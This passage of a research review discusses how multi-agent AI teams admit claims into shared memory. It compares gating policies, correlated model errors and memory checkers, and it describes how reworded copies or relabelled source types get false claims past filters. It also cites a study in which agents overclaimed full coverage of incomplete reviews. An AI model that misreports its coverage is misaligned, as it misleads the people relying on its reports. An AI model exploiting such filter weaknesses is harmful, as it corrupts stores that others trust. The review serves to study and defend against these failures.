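| Policy | Admitted | Unsafe among those admitted | Sent to review | Safe claims admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every observation | 120 | 53 (44.2%) | 0 | 100% |
| Check sources and scope | 105 | 39 (37.1%) | 5 | 98.5% |
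| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 45 | 97.0% |
| Review everything correlated | 61 | 2 (3.3%) | 59 | 88.1% |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 (3.2%) | 83 | 44.8% |

GovMem cut the unsafe share from 37.1 to 3.2 per cent, mostly by sending 69 per cent of the candidates to review. A simpler rule, which sends every candidate without independent support to a person and applies the ordinary source and scope checks to the rest, was about as safe. GovMem required 24 more reviews than that rule and admitted 29 fewer safe claims and one fewer unsafe claim. The researchers say that GovMem doesn't beat the simple rule.

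GovMem admitted so few candidates that its safety figure is also imprecise. On the 35 candidates set aside for testing, its unsafe share was 11.1 per cent, or one in nine, with an interval from 0 to 37.5 per cent.

The labels also favour these rules. Annotators could call a candidate safe only if its support was independent or explicitly verified, so a true claim resting on a copied source might count as unsafe. A policy that withholds claims without independent support therefore does well partly because it applies the same criterion as the labels. The 3 per cent figures are hard to read as the rate of false claims in the store for this reason.

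Among 83 candidates, 15 per cent of the 46 with independent support were unsafe, compared with 84 per cent of the other 37. But only three of the 83 rested on a copied source, and the ordinary source and scope checks had already kept those out. GovMem's advantage over those checks came from other groups, such as candidates with low-trust or unknown support. It was also too cautious with independently supported candidates, admitting only 16 of the 46 although 39 were safe.

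GovMem did much worse on other people's agents. Qi and colleagues picked 133 candidate memories from the work records of two public coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Of these, 11 had passed a verification check, 72 had been promoted by GovMem but marked as suspect in an earlier screening, and 50 were borderline. Reviewers judged none of them safe to store automatically, rejecting 114 and leaving 19 for further review.

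The researchers chose difficult cases, so this doesn't mean that coding agents never write anything worth keeping. The 11 verified candidates are more worrying because they were supposed to be the good ones. Their "verification" was usually standard output from a testing tool, a warning, a file listing or the agent's own account of its debugging. Counting the independent sources behind such text wouldn't help much, because the text contained no reusable claim.

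The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 78 of the 133 candidates, or 59 per cent. Given how often each reviewer used each verdict, they would have agreed on about 48 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.208, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Most disagreements were over whether to reject a candidate or send it for review, and the reviewers never both called one safe, so the main result still holds. But they also agreed on the type of dependence in only 56 per cent of cases. If two people who have the evidence often can't agree on how a claim's supports are related, a policy that needs this information will often be given the wrong answer.

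### A team of agents with a gate on its memory

Qi and colleagues prepared an experiment to test whether badly chosen memories harm later work, but had not run it. Li and colleagues' Correlated Promotion Benchmark measures what happens after a claim enters shared memory.

In its live part, six agents share a store for six rounds. Each round, agents receive any documents assigned to them, read entries from the store and propose one-sentence claims. They cite their documents and are told to name any entry a claim relies on. For each claim, the policy either admits it, asks for more evidence, keeps it private or abstains. Only admitted claims enter the store, where the other agents can read them from the next round. At the end, a separate reader answers a question using only the store.

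The documents are fictional, so the researchers can decide in advance what is true and which documents copy which. In one scenario, two agents receive web texts in round two that name different people as the new head of a county board. In round four, another agent receives an official register document that confirms one of the names. In other scenarios, one agent receives a fact and a second agent sometimes receives corroboration. In others, the background and the answer arrive in different rounds. In the last group, one agent receives two documents at once, and the second either copies the first or independently makes the same claim.

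Li and colleagues ran 100 configurations with each of four models, using the same model for the agents, the reader and any judge. They compared eight policies, including one that admits nothing and one, share-all, that admits everything. The majority vote admits a claim with a supporting citation if nothing in view contradicts it. A language-model judge reads the claim, its documents and the visible entries, then chooses an action. The governance rule admits a claim only if it has current support from an authoritative type of source and nothing contradicts it.

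The other three policies look for independent support. The independence vote requires two supporting sources after merging near-duplicates, DEPEN discounts suspected copiers, and GovMem's simple rule is to review everything correlated. The policies made identical decisions on the three open models and differed only slightly on Claude Opus 5, so the independence vote can represent all of them here.

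Each cell gives the share of false claims admitted, then the share of true ones.

| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% / 96.4% | 64.9% / 45.9% | 10.8% / 10.0% | 67.2% / 52.9% |
| Model as judge | 100% / 100% | 98.8% / 97.5% | 32.5% / 32.3% | 47.3% / 43.5% |
| Governance rule | 16.1% / 48.1% | 14.5% / 46.3% | 13.7% / 13.3% | 12.0% / 34.8% |
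| Independence vote | 30.6% / 12.7% | 25.8% / 12.3% | 11.9% / 5.1% | 25.0% / 10.8% |

The judge let in false and true claims at almost the same rate with every model, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is no evidence for a claim. Approval by the governance rule has a ratio of about 3 on Qwen, Gemma and Claude. Approval by the independence vote has a ratio of 0.4 on Qwen, so finding a claim in the store would be a reason to doubt it.

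That last figure largely reflects the mix of scenarios. An agent received a false claim backed by a second document in 30 of these 100 configurations, and a true claim backed by one in only ten, so a rule requiring two sources was bound to admit more false claims than true ones. The scenarios described below are a fairer test because they present true and false claims in the same forms.

The rates for Llama can also mislead, because its agents proposed the same claims repeatedly. The majority vote rejected 89 per cent of their false proposals, but the store still held a false entry on nearly as many reader visits as under share-all, because one admitted copy exposes the same readers as ten. The final answers are a better guide, and the next table gives their range across the four models.

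| Policy | Reader gave a false answer | Reader gave the true answer, where there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Share-all | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Governance rule | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Independence vote | 11–18% | 17% |

By this measure, the independence vote reduced false answers by more than half, but it also eliminated most of the true ones. Only the governance rule, which doesn't count sources, kept false answers rare without leaving the store nearly empty.

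### Why true claims are turned away

With all four models, the independence vote admitted nothing, true or false, in any of the 60 configurations outside the group with two documents. Some of these configurations gave a second agent corroboration for the first agent's claim, so one might expect a policy that counts sources to find two.

This seems to result from how the benchmark presents claims. The policy judges each claim by the documents that claim cites. If one agent cites P and another cites Q for the same fact, the policy counts one source for each claim and refuses both. A policy that set the first claim aside and pooled its sources with those of later claims could have counted two sources, but none of the eight policies did this. Li and colleagues say their tests show that merging copies lets a policy refuse copies, but not that it lets a policy admit real corroboration. They also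 only presume that the corroborating documents are independent, because the documents have different citations.

A fixed threshold can give the wrong result even when the policy counts sources correctly. Suppose a claim should enter the store once it is more likely true than false, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the timeout example. If the claim starts at a probability of 0.2, one report raises it to 0.43 and two raise it to 0.69, so the policy should require two sources. If it starts at 0.5, one report raises it to 0.75, so one is enough. A test that is right 95 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises a claim from 0.2 to 0.83 on its own. A two-source rule would exclude that claim but admit one supported by two weaker reports.

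Merging reports can also lose evidence, unless the reports are pure copies. In their problems with three reports per source, Shao and colleagues also compared two ways of giving each source a single vote, keeping its first report or taking the majority of the three. When reports from the same source had a correlation of 0.3, keeping the first gave an average squared error of 0.0235, and taking the majority gave 0.0052. Suppose B and C had both gone back to log L, read it properly and written "60 seconds". A policy that kept only the earliest entry from each source would keep A's misreading and discard the two corrections.

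Hand-written rules may also miss patterns that a trained program would detect. The benchmark's other part contains 400 test cases assembled from public fact-checking and encyclopaedia data, with invented agents added. The best rule chose the prescribed action in 36.8 per cent of them, while two simple classifiers trained on similar cases did so in about 65 per cent. But the benchmark prescribes admitting only supported claims with enough independent sources, so the classifiers learned to follow that specification. They needed all the evidence for a case at once, so they couldn't run in the live teams.

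### The same claim in three forms

To separate the effect of copying from that of falsehood, Li and colleagues gave an agent a true or false claim and a second document, which was a word-for-word copy, a reworded copy, or an independent restatement labelled as an official register document. They added two diagnostic policies to show what better copy detection could achieve. One, the lineage oracle, is an independence vote with perfect information about which documents are copies. The other treats two texts as copies if a language model classifies each as implying the other, so this policy can detect paraphrases.

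The cells show how often each policy admitted the claim when it was false, then when it was true.

| Policy | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Independent restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% / 90% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 97% |
| Model as judge | 55% / 50% | 57% / 55% | 80% / 93% |
| Governance rule | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |
| Independence vote | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
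| Copies matched by meaning | 0% / 0% | 10% / 15% | 95% / 95% |
| Lineage oracle | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

In most rows, whether a claim is admitted depends far more on the form of the second document than on whether the claim is true. Rewording gets most copies past the independence vote because it lowers the text's similarity below the vote's threshold. The vote admitted 100 per cent of reworded true claims and 72 per cent of reworded false ones, but these figures are not directly comparable because the false cases come from all four models and the true ones from only Qwen and Claude. On Qwen alone, the rates were 100 and 90 per cent.

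Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, found a similar weakness in his filter, which detects reprinted web pages by comparing short runs of words. The filter merged every group of copies when about 15 per cent of the wording had changed. At about 30 per cent it merged 40 per cent of the groups, and at about 45 per cent it merged none. An agent that restates a note in its own words, as B did with m1, could easily change that much of the wording.

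Matching by meaning closes most of this gap and appears to lose little, since it still admits 95 per cent of independent restatements. But this policy compares only the text, so it could tell independent restatements from copies only if the two documents in an independent pair said somewhat different things. Like CAMA, it might merge the results of separate tests that agents had recorded in similar words.

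The lineage oracle can't count a copy as independent evidence, and it rejects every copy. It still admits 95 per cent of the false claims that have an independent restatement. More information about lineage wouldn't fix this, because two independent sources can both be wrong.

Independence still has value despite the equal admission rates. In the timeout example, two agents that investigate separately both report 30 seconds with probability 0.56 if it is true and 0.06 if it is false. A claim is therefore about nine times as likely to gain two independent supporters when it is true as when it is false. The benchmark contains ten false and ten true scenarios of this kind per model, so it tests how the oracle handles a false claim with independent support, not how often one would arise.

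The governance rule works perfectly on the copies in the table only because it checks source labels and those copies were labelled as web text. When the researchers labelled the reworded false copy as a register document, readers under this rule went from never asserting the false claim to asserting it in 70 per cent of configurations. Checking labels may be good enough where someone reliable controls them, but it offers little help in the timeout example. A log and a test are both direct observations of the service, so a source-type label wouldn't separate m1 from m4.

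The tests are small, with ten configurations per model in each cell, so a policy that refused all ten could still admit about a quarter of such claims in the long run. Li and colleagues present the live results as descriptive and run no significance tests on them. Some outcomes also depended on document arrival order. Under share-all, swapping the order changed the number of true or false entries stored in six of ten pairs on Gemma, all ten on Llama, and none on Qwen.

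### Two existing systems at the gate

Most policies in the benchmark are the researchers' own versions of published ideas, but they also installed parts of two real systems. Mem0, the duplicate-merging system mentioned earlier, served as the store. The share of admitted claims it merged ranged from 5 per cent on Qwen to 86 per cent on Llama. Readers' rate of false answers changed little, however much Mem0 merged. It rose from 45 to 51 per cent on Qwen, fell from 47 to 41 per cent on Llama, and hardly changed on the other two models. When Mem0 received only claims that the governance rule had passed, false answers fell to between 6 and 9 per cent, about what the rule achieved alone.

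The other system, A-MemGuard, is a defence against planted memories. Its consistency check compares a claim with the claim's cited documents and the five most similar visible entries. It rejected no false claims on Qwen or Claude, 1 per cent of them on Gemma and 18 per cent on Llama. On Claude it still held back about half of all proposals, including about a third of the true ones.

The check was unlikely to catch the false claims here, because they came with documents that supported them. In A's case, log L doesn't support m1, so a check against the log could catch the mistake. But such checks often pass unsupported claims. Liu and Zhao asked three models to vet 391 stored memories, 78 of which the conversation history didn't support. Across models and ways of checking, 59 to 89 per cent of the unsupported memories passed.

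Showing the models more of the history mainly reduced the opposite error, rejecting valid memories. Among valid memories with incomplete citations, the share that Gemma kept rose from 58.0 to 95.5 per cent. Given the longer history, Qwen approved 90.1 per cent of supported memories and 80.8 per cent of unsupported ones. Its approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, the same as agreement from the writer in the earlier example who copied four times in five.

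### What a reader does with a false entry

All four reader models repeated a false entry 97 to 99 per cent of the time when it had no true one beside it. This is little evidence of how gullible the models are, because their instructions described the store as a memory of "vetted beliefs" and told them to answer only from it. A reader that followed those instructions would repeat the false entry every time. The same readers always declined to answer when the policy had admitted nothing.

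The figure shows how much depends on the admission decision when a reader has no other source to check. An agent that could rerun D's test or open log L might behave quite differently, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

Models differed more when memory held a true entry alongside the false one. The 15 per cent reported earlier covers only answers that gave the false value alone, and another 46 of the 160 answers gave both values. With those included, the false value appeared in 60 per cent of Qwen's answers, 43 per cent of Gemma's, 33 per cent of Llama's and 16 per cent of Claude's. An answer that gives both values at least alerts the reader to the conflict. The independence vote would reject m4 for having only one source, and so remove the protection that a true entry gives.

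### Does writing back add errors, or only copies?

In the last experiment, which bears directly on circular self-confirmation, Li and colleagues reran share-all on 60 configurations but stopped the agents from reading the store. The final reader could still read it. If agents had been generating errors by reading and restating each other's claims, this change should have reduced the number of false entries.

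| | Qwen, agents read the store | Qwen, no reading | Claude, agents read the store | Claude, no reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per configuration | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| False claims proposed per configuration | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False entries written, total | 33 | 33 | 28 | 27 |
| Configurations that held a false entry | 55% | 55% | 42% | 45% |
| Reader gave a false answer | 30% | 25% | 27% | 23% |

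On Claude, nearly three-quarters of the proposals disappeared, but only one false entry did. The false claims came from the documents and reached the store whether or not the agents read one another. The readers' false answers fell by only two or three configurations out of 60. This is good evidence that the loop itself was not producing the errors in these teams.

Li and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the loop adds agreement to falsehoods the documents had already supplied. Their counts for Claude suggest a milder interpretation. False claims per configuration stayed at 0.5, so the proposals that disappeared must have been almost entirely true or noncommittal. They note that Claude's agents often cited a false document while hedging or commenting on it, without asserting what it said. Claude Opus 5 also did the grading that separates these cases from assertions, and it agreed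 with a person's blind labels on 87 per cent of a sample of 120 claims from all four models.

Testing Llama without reading would have revealed more, because its agents produced so many uncited restatements, but the researchers didn't do this. A false entry was present in 63 per cent of Llama's configurations and 62 per cent of Qwen's, and readers gave false answers in 47 and 45 per cent respectively. The similar rates hint that Llama's agents filled the store with copies of falsehoods that would have been there anyway.

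The experiment also gives a rough check on declared lineage. When the Claude agents could read the store, 189 of their proposals named an entry they relied on. When they couldn't read it, they made about 366 fewer proposals. If those missing proposals were the ones that depended on the store, the agents declared only about half of them. The Qwen agents never declared anything, so a policy that relied on declarations to find copies would have missed every copy they made.

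None of this settles what the loop does under a policy that counts support. Share-all admits a false claim the first time anyone proposes it, so later agreement can't affect whether it is admitted. If a policy required a second supporter, B's restatement of m1 might get the claim admitted. The benchmark couldn't easily show this even with another policy, because agents never see claims that the policy has refused and so can't restate them. Agents could restate refused claims if they also exchanged messages or could see each other's drafts.

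Copies might also do harm later, since in the small sample described earlier, a true entry seemed to protect readers less when several false ones appeared alongside it. No policy in the comparison ever withdrew an entry, so all 1,695 false entries that the policies admitted stayed in place. The benchmark therefore did not measure what happens when A deletes m1 and the copies remain.

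## How can a team get a second opinion that is really independent?

Even a perfect record of where each memory entry came from can't reveal errors that agents share because they have the same weights, prompts or training text. A team has to know how large that overlap is to judge how much a second opinion is worth.

### Separate answers, shared mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much different models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven companies each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. No model saw another's answers, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which reduces the effective number of sources from nine to 2.18.

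All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9 per cent of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share, since the answer key came from people's opinions. But Kohli also had the models choose the better of two responses to problems with a fixed answer key, and the effective number was 1.99. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the result on the sentence pairs, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

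*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 60 per cent figure given earlier for how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Those questions had three wrong options each, so random guessing would have produced 33 per cent. On a second set, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which probably explains part of the gap, but a second agent is likely to repeat a tempting mistake, such as taking a retry interval for a timeout.

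Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A better model makes fewer errors, but another good model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current models.

A cheaper way to seek variety is to give copies of one model different roles. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026), three copies of Qwen2.5-14B worked on 100 school maths problems as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. Software turned each agent's reasoning into an embedding. The average cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.888, where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 that they are at right angles. The researchers also calculated an effective rank, which measures how many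 directions the embeddings spread across:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j)

Here p_j is the share of the total spread that lies in direction j. The result was 2.17 out of a possible 3.

This is a different measure from Kohli's 2.18, although the two look similar. Three embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.888 between each pair have an effective rank of about 2.2, but three agents whose errors had a correlation of 0.888 would be worth only 1.1 independent agents.

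Similar reasoning doesn't establish that agents share errors. Any texts about the same maths problem will resemble each other to some extent, and two accounts of log L that differ only in the final number would have nearly the same embedding, although at most one could be right. Two agents could also reach the same false answer by arguments that look different.

The measured similarity also depends on the embedding model, and a different model gave 0.908. When the researchers adjusted the embeddings to be at right angles to each other and used them to weight the agents' votes, accuracy was 83 per cent, against 87 per cent without the adjustment. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so making the embeddings look more diverse brought no clear benefit. To find out whether agents share errors, a team has to test them on questions with known answers.

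### Answering before reading the store

The simplest precaution is for each agent to answer from its own evidence before it reads the store. The store keeps this first answer even if the agent later revises it. B's first answer then can't have come from m1, and a later reader can count first answers separately from revisions.

Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* shows why it is hard to undo other agents' influence afterwards. Models answered multiple-choice questions alone, learned how many of their peers had chosen a different answer, and answered again. Changing an answer does harm if the first answer was right, and can help only if it was wrong. A filter that blocks harmful changes therefore has to work out whether the first answer was right, which the model was already unsure about.

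Hu tested signals that such a filter might use, including the model's stated confidence and its internal activity. Given one right and one wrong first answer, the best signal ranked the right one higher 64 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model and questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A filter strict enough to catch about 95 per cent of the harmful changes also blocked most of the helpful ones. The models' written reasons for changing their answers didn't help to distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones.

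Groups had the same difficulty. On one set of questions, when most agents in a group started with the right answer, the group ended with it at least 71 per cent of the time. When most started with a wrong answer, the group reached the right one at most 32 per cent of the time, and increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference.

Hu concludes that teams should add information before agents revise their answers instead of filtering the revisions, but the measurements support only part of this advice. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers unanimously backed a wrong one as when the peers were divided. A divided panel also puts less pressure on the model, so this difference doesn't show how much new evidence would help. Hu recommends retrieved evidence and outside verifiers too, but the peers in this experiment supplied only a count of votes.

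The debates that Becker and colleagues ran also favour answering separately, since discussion with one misled agent in three brought no significant gain.

When agents answer before reading the store, they duplicate work, but not all of them need to do this. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as among Kohli's models, two agents are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, five to 2.0 and ten to 2.2. A team of ten could therefore have two or three agents answer first and let the rest start from the store.

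The agents that answer first also need evidence to work from. If E can see neither the log nor the service, its first answer will be a guess. Since 30 seconds is a common setting, that guess could easily match m1 without adding any evidence.

### Going back to the source, or measuring again

An agent that finds m1 can reread log L, which might expose A's misreading. This usually takes little work when the entry points to a particular line. It takes more when the source is a long document, because the agent has to read thousands of tokens that a summary was meant to spare it. The source may also no longer exist.

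An agent with access to the source may still read it carelessly, as Liu and Zhao found when models approved memories that the conversation didn't support. How an agent words the question may matter. If B asks whether the log shows a 30-second timeout, the retry line seems to confirm it. If B asks what happens every 30 seconds and which program does it, B has to notice that the client is retrying.

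A new measurement is more independent because the result comes from the service, and a model's tendency to misread retry lines can't affect when the service drops a slow request. The closest evidence comes from Asadolahi and colleagues, whose grader improved far more when it looked up outside evidence than when it used a stronger model.

Tests take time, may disturb a working system, and can't always reproduce something that happened last week. The agent also has to design the test and interpret the result, and it can repeat an old mistake if it uses the same instrument. Suppose D had sent its slow requests through the client that produced log L. The client would have retried after 30 seconds, and D might have recorded this as the service's timeout.

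### Another model, another tool or an outside checker

Running B on another company's model may help, but less than one might expect. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven companies, the effective number of judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Having fewer judges explains some of the drop, but the average correlation between judges must also have risen, from 0.39 to about 0.44. The best models apparently tended to fail on the same hard items.

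Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from different companies, yet their errors were the most similar of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. The least similar pair had a correlation of 0.16. By the same formula, the first pair counts as 1.25 independent judges and the second as 1.72, so measured overlap is a better guide to independence than whether the models come from different companies. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions. A team would need about that many questions with known answers, preferably from its own kind of work, since models that make different errors on sentence pairs might still make the same errors on logs.

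Different models can err almost independently, as the two reviewers of retail lessons did in the study by Zhu, Qi and colleagues. But a different tool may change the kind of error more than a different model does. For example, a short script could list every event in log L that repeats at 30-second intervals and the program that caused it. The script won't leave out the program's name, and anyone can easily rerun it. But if an agent that has already misread the log writes the script, the script may label the retries as timeouts.

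Teams often use another model as an outside checker. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. If a checker only reads m1 and decides whether it sounds right, its approval is therefore more like another vote than a test of the claim.

People's errors may be less alike than models' errors. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on the sentence tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate favours people because their own majority supplied the answer key. Human review is expensive at scale, and GovMem needed it for most of its candidate memories.

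### Can the store check itself?

Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026), in *EQUIMEM*, propose a checker that doesn't ask any model for its opinion. EquiMem compares each proposed entry with what the store already holds. For stores that use embeddings, it calculates:

score = √(detection × alignment)

Detection falls when the new entry has unusually many close neighbours. Alignment falls when adding the entry would change the results of searches other agents are already making. EquiMem admits the entry if it scores at least the median for recently admitted entries, and gives low-scoring entries less weight in later searches.

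In one example, an agent proposes an entry that names Tobe Hooper as the director of *E.T.* The store already has an entry that correctly names Steven Spielberg, and the new one would replace it at the top of another agent's search results. EquiMem gives the new entry a score of 0.24, below the threshold of 0.52, and rejects it. A filter for unusual wording and a model acting as judge both accept it.

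EquiMem did better than the other safeguards across the tests. On questions that required combining several facts, for instance, one team of agents answered 33.6 per cent correctly with an unprotected store, 44.5 per cent with the best rival safeguard and 56.1 per cent with EquiMem. The comparison with existing entries therefore seems useful when most of those entries are right.

EquiMem doesn't help when the store is already wrong. If the existing entry had named Hooper, a correct entry naming Spielberg would have displaced it from the same search, and EquiMem would have marked the correction down. In the timeout example, m4 differs from m1 by only one number, so their embeddings are similar. With m1, m2 and m3 already in the store, m4 would get about the same score as another copy of m1. The formula doesn't take into account which entry came from a test of the service.

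Meng and colleagues describe two failures that could start the circle. In one, an entry added to a nearly empty store can get the maximum score of 1.0 whether it is true or false, because there is nothing to compare it with. A misreading like A's could enter this way and become part of the standard for later entries.

The other failure happens when most of the agents share a misconception. A conversation implies that Alice's new job is in Boston, but an agent proposes that it is in New York. Four of the five other agents have the same bias and already assume New York in their searches. The false entry fits those searches, so it scores 0.70, above the threshold of 0.55, and enters the store.

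Meng and colleagues attribute both failures to the available data rather than the design, and suggest using different models to make the agents' searches less alike. That might help, although Kohli's results suggest the overlap would remain substantial. Neither a check against the store nor CAMA's search for missing evidence can supply an observation that nobody has made, although CAMA's search might find m4 if an earlier search had missed it.

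### The case for sharing

Agents that are kept apart may repeat each other's work, and if they each read different documents, they may all miss a disagreement between two of them. In GitHub's trial, developers merged more of the agent's changes when it had memory, which suggests that shared notes can be worth having.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested whether agents notice such conflicts. They planted 73 conflicts between figures, such as two values for the same year's revenue, across 11 tasks in which agents review a company's documents for a legal report. In one condition, a single agent did all the work. In another, a lead agent could delegate to workers but could also read the documents itself. In the strictest condition, workers read separate sets of documents and the lead saw only their reports. Each condition had the same budget per task,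 and the table pools two runs with each of three models.

| | Single agent | Delegation allowed | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both conflicting figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report identified the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the agents found both figures more often, but their final reports identified fewer conflicts. Most of the loss occurred when workers reported to the lead. When the workers had read both figures between them, they passed both on in only 35.2 per cent of cases. A worker that sees only one revenue figure has no reason to suspect it and may leave it out of a summary.

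The results also depended on whether one worker had read both figures. When it had, the final report identified 34.2 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 22.5 per cent for the single agent on the same cases. When two workers had read one figure each, the final report identified only 10.0 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for the single agent. The split workers did worse even though the comparison favoured them, since Zhang and colleagues chose cases in which the workers had found both figures and the single agent might not have.

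Even when the lead had received both figures, it identified only 17.1 per cent of conflicts in its report if the figures came from different workers, compared with 72.2 per cent if one worker had supplied both. This may be partly because a worker that reported both had already noticed the conflict. A lead that receives figures from several workers may need an explicit instruction to compare them.

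The study doesn't isolate separation as the cause, because required delegation also prevented the lead from reading the documents. The effect of required delegation also varied by model, with detection falling by 5.5 percentage points for each of the two GPT models but rising by 2.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The best condition, optional delegation, wasn't always a test of sharing. The GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers reported both figures in only one of 146 cases per model. Only Haiku delegated heavily in that condition, and its detection rate rose from 15.8 to 30.1 per cent.

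A lead also can't assume that a worker who reports a finished review has read everything. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared six models with delegation either required or prohibited. Agents read a larger share of the material when delegation was required, but when reviews were incomplete, they still sometimes claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gaps.

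Agents can share their work and still form independent opinions if they observe first and share afterwards. Two agents can make their own observations without seeing each other's conclusions, then give a third agent their figures and sources. The third agent can compare the figures and, if they differ, reopen the sources. If the first two agents share only a summary such as "timeout confirmed", the third has no figures to compare.

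### One more look at the timeout

E has found all four timeout entries. If it asks another copy of its model to read them, that copy will probably reach the same judgement. Recounting the entries can correct the weight given to log L, but L and test T are still the only evidence. Suppose E can also open the service's configuration file, which contains the timeout setting.

If a reading of the file is right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of those in the earlier reports, it has a likelihood ratio of 19. The table shows the probability E should then assign to 30 seconds, depending on whether it counted entries or sources beforehand.

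| How E counted | Probability of 30 seconds before looking | If the file gives 30 seconds | If the file gives 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| By source | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| By entry | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

Even if E had counted the copies as separate evidence, finding 60 seconds in the file would lower the probability to 0.11. One check of the file can therefore outweigh the repeated entries, even if E never discovers that m2 and m3 were copies.

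The file may not be enough to establish the timeout if another program sits in front of the service and applies its own. E could then send a slow request along the route that users take, without using the client from log L. E should record the value it saw and where it saw it, so that the next agent can repeat the check.
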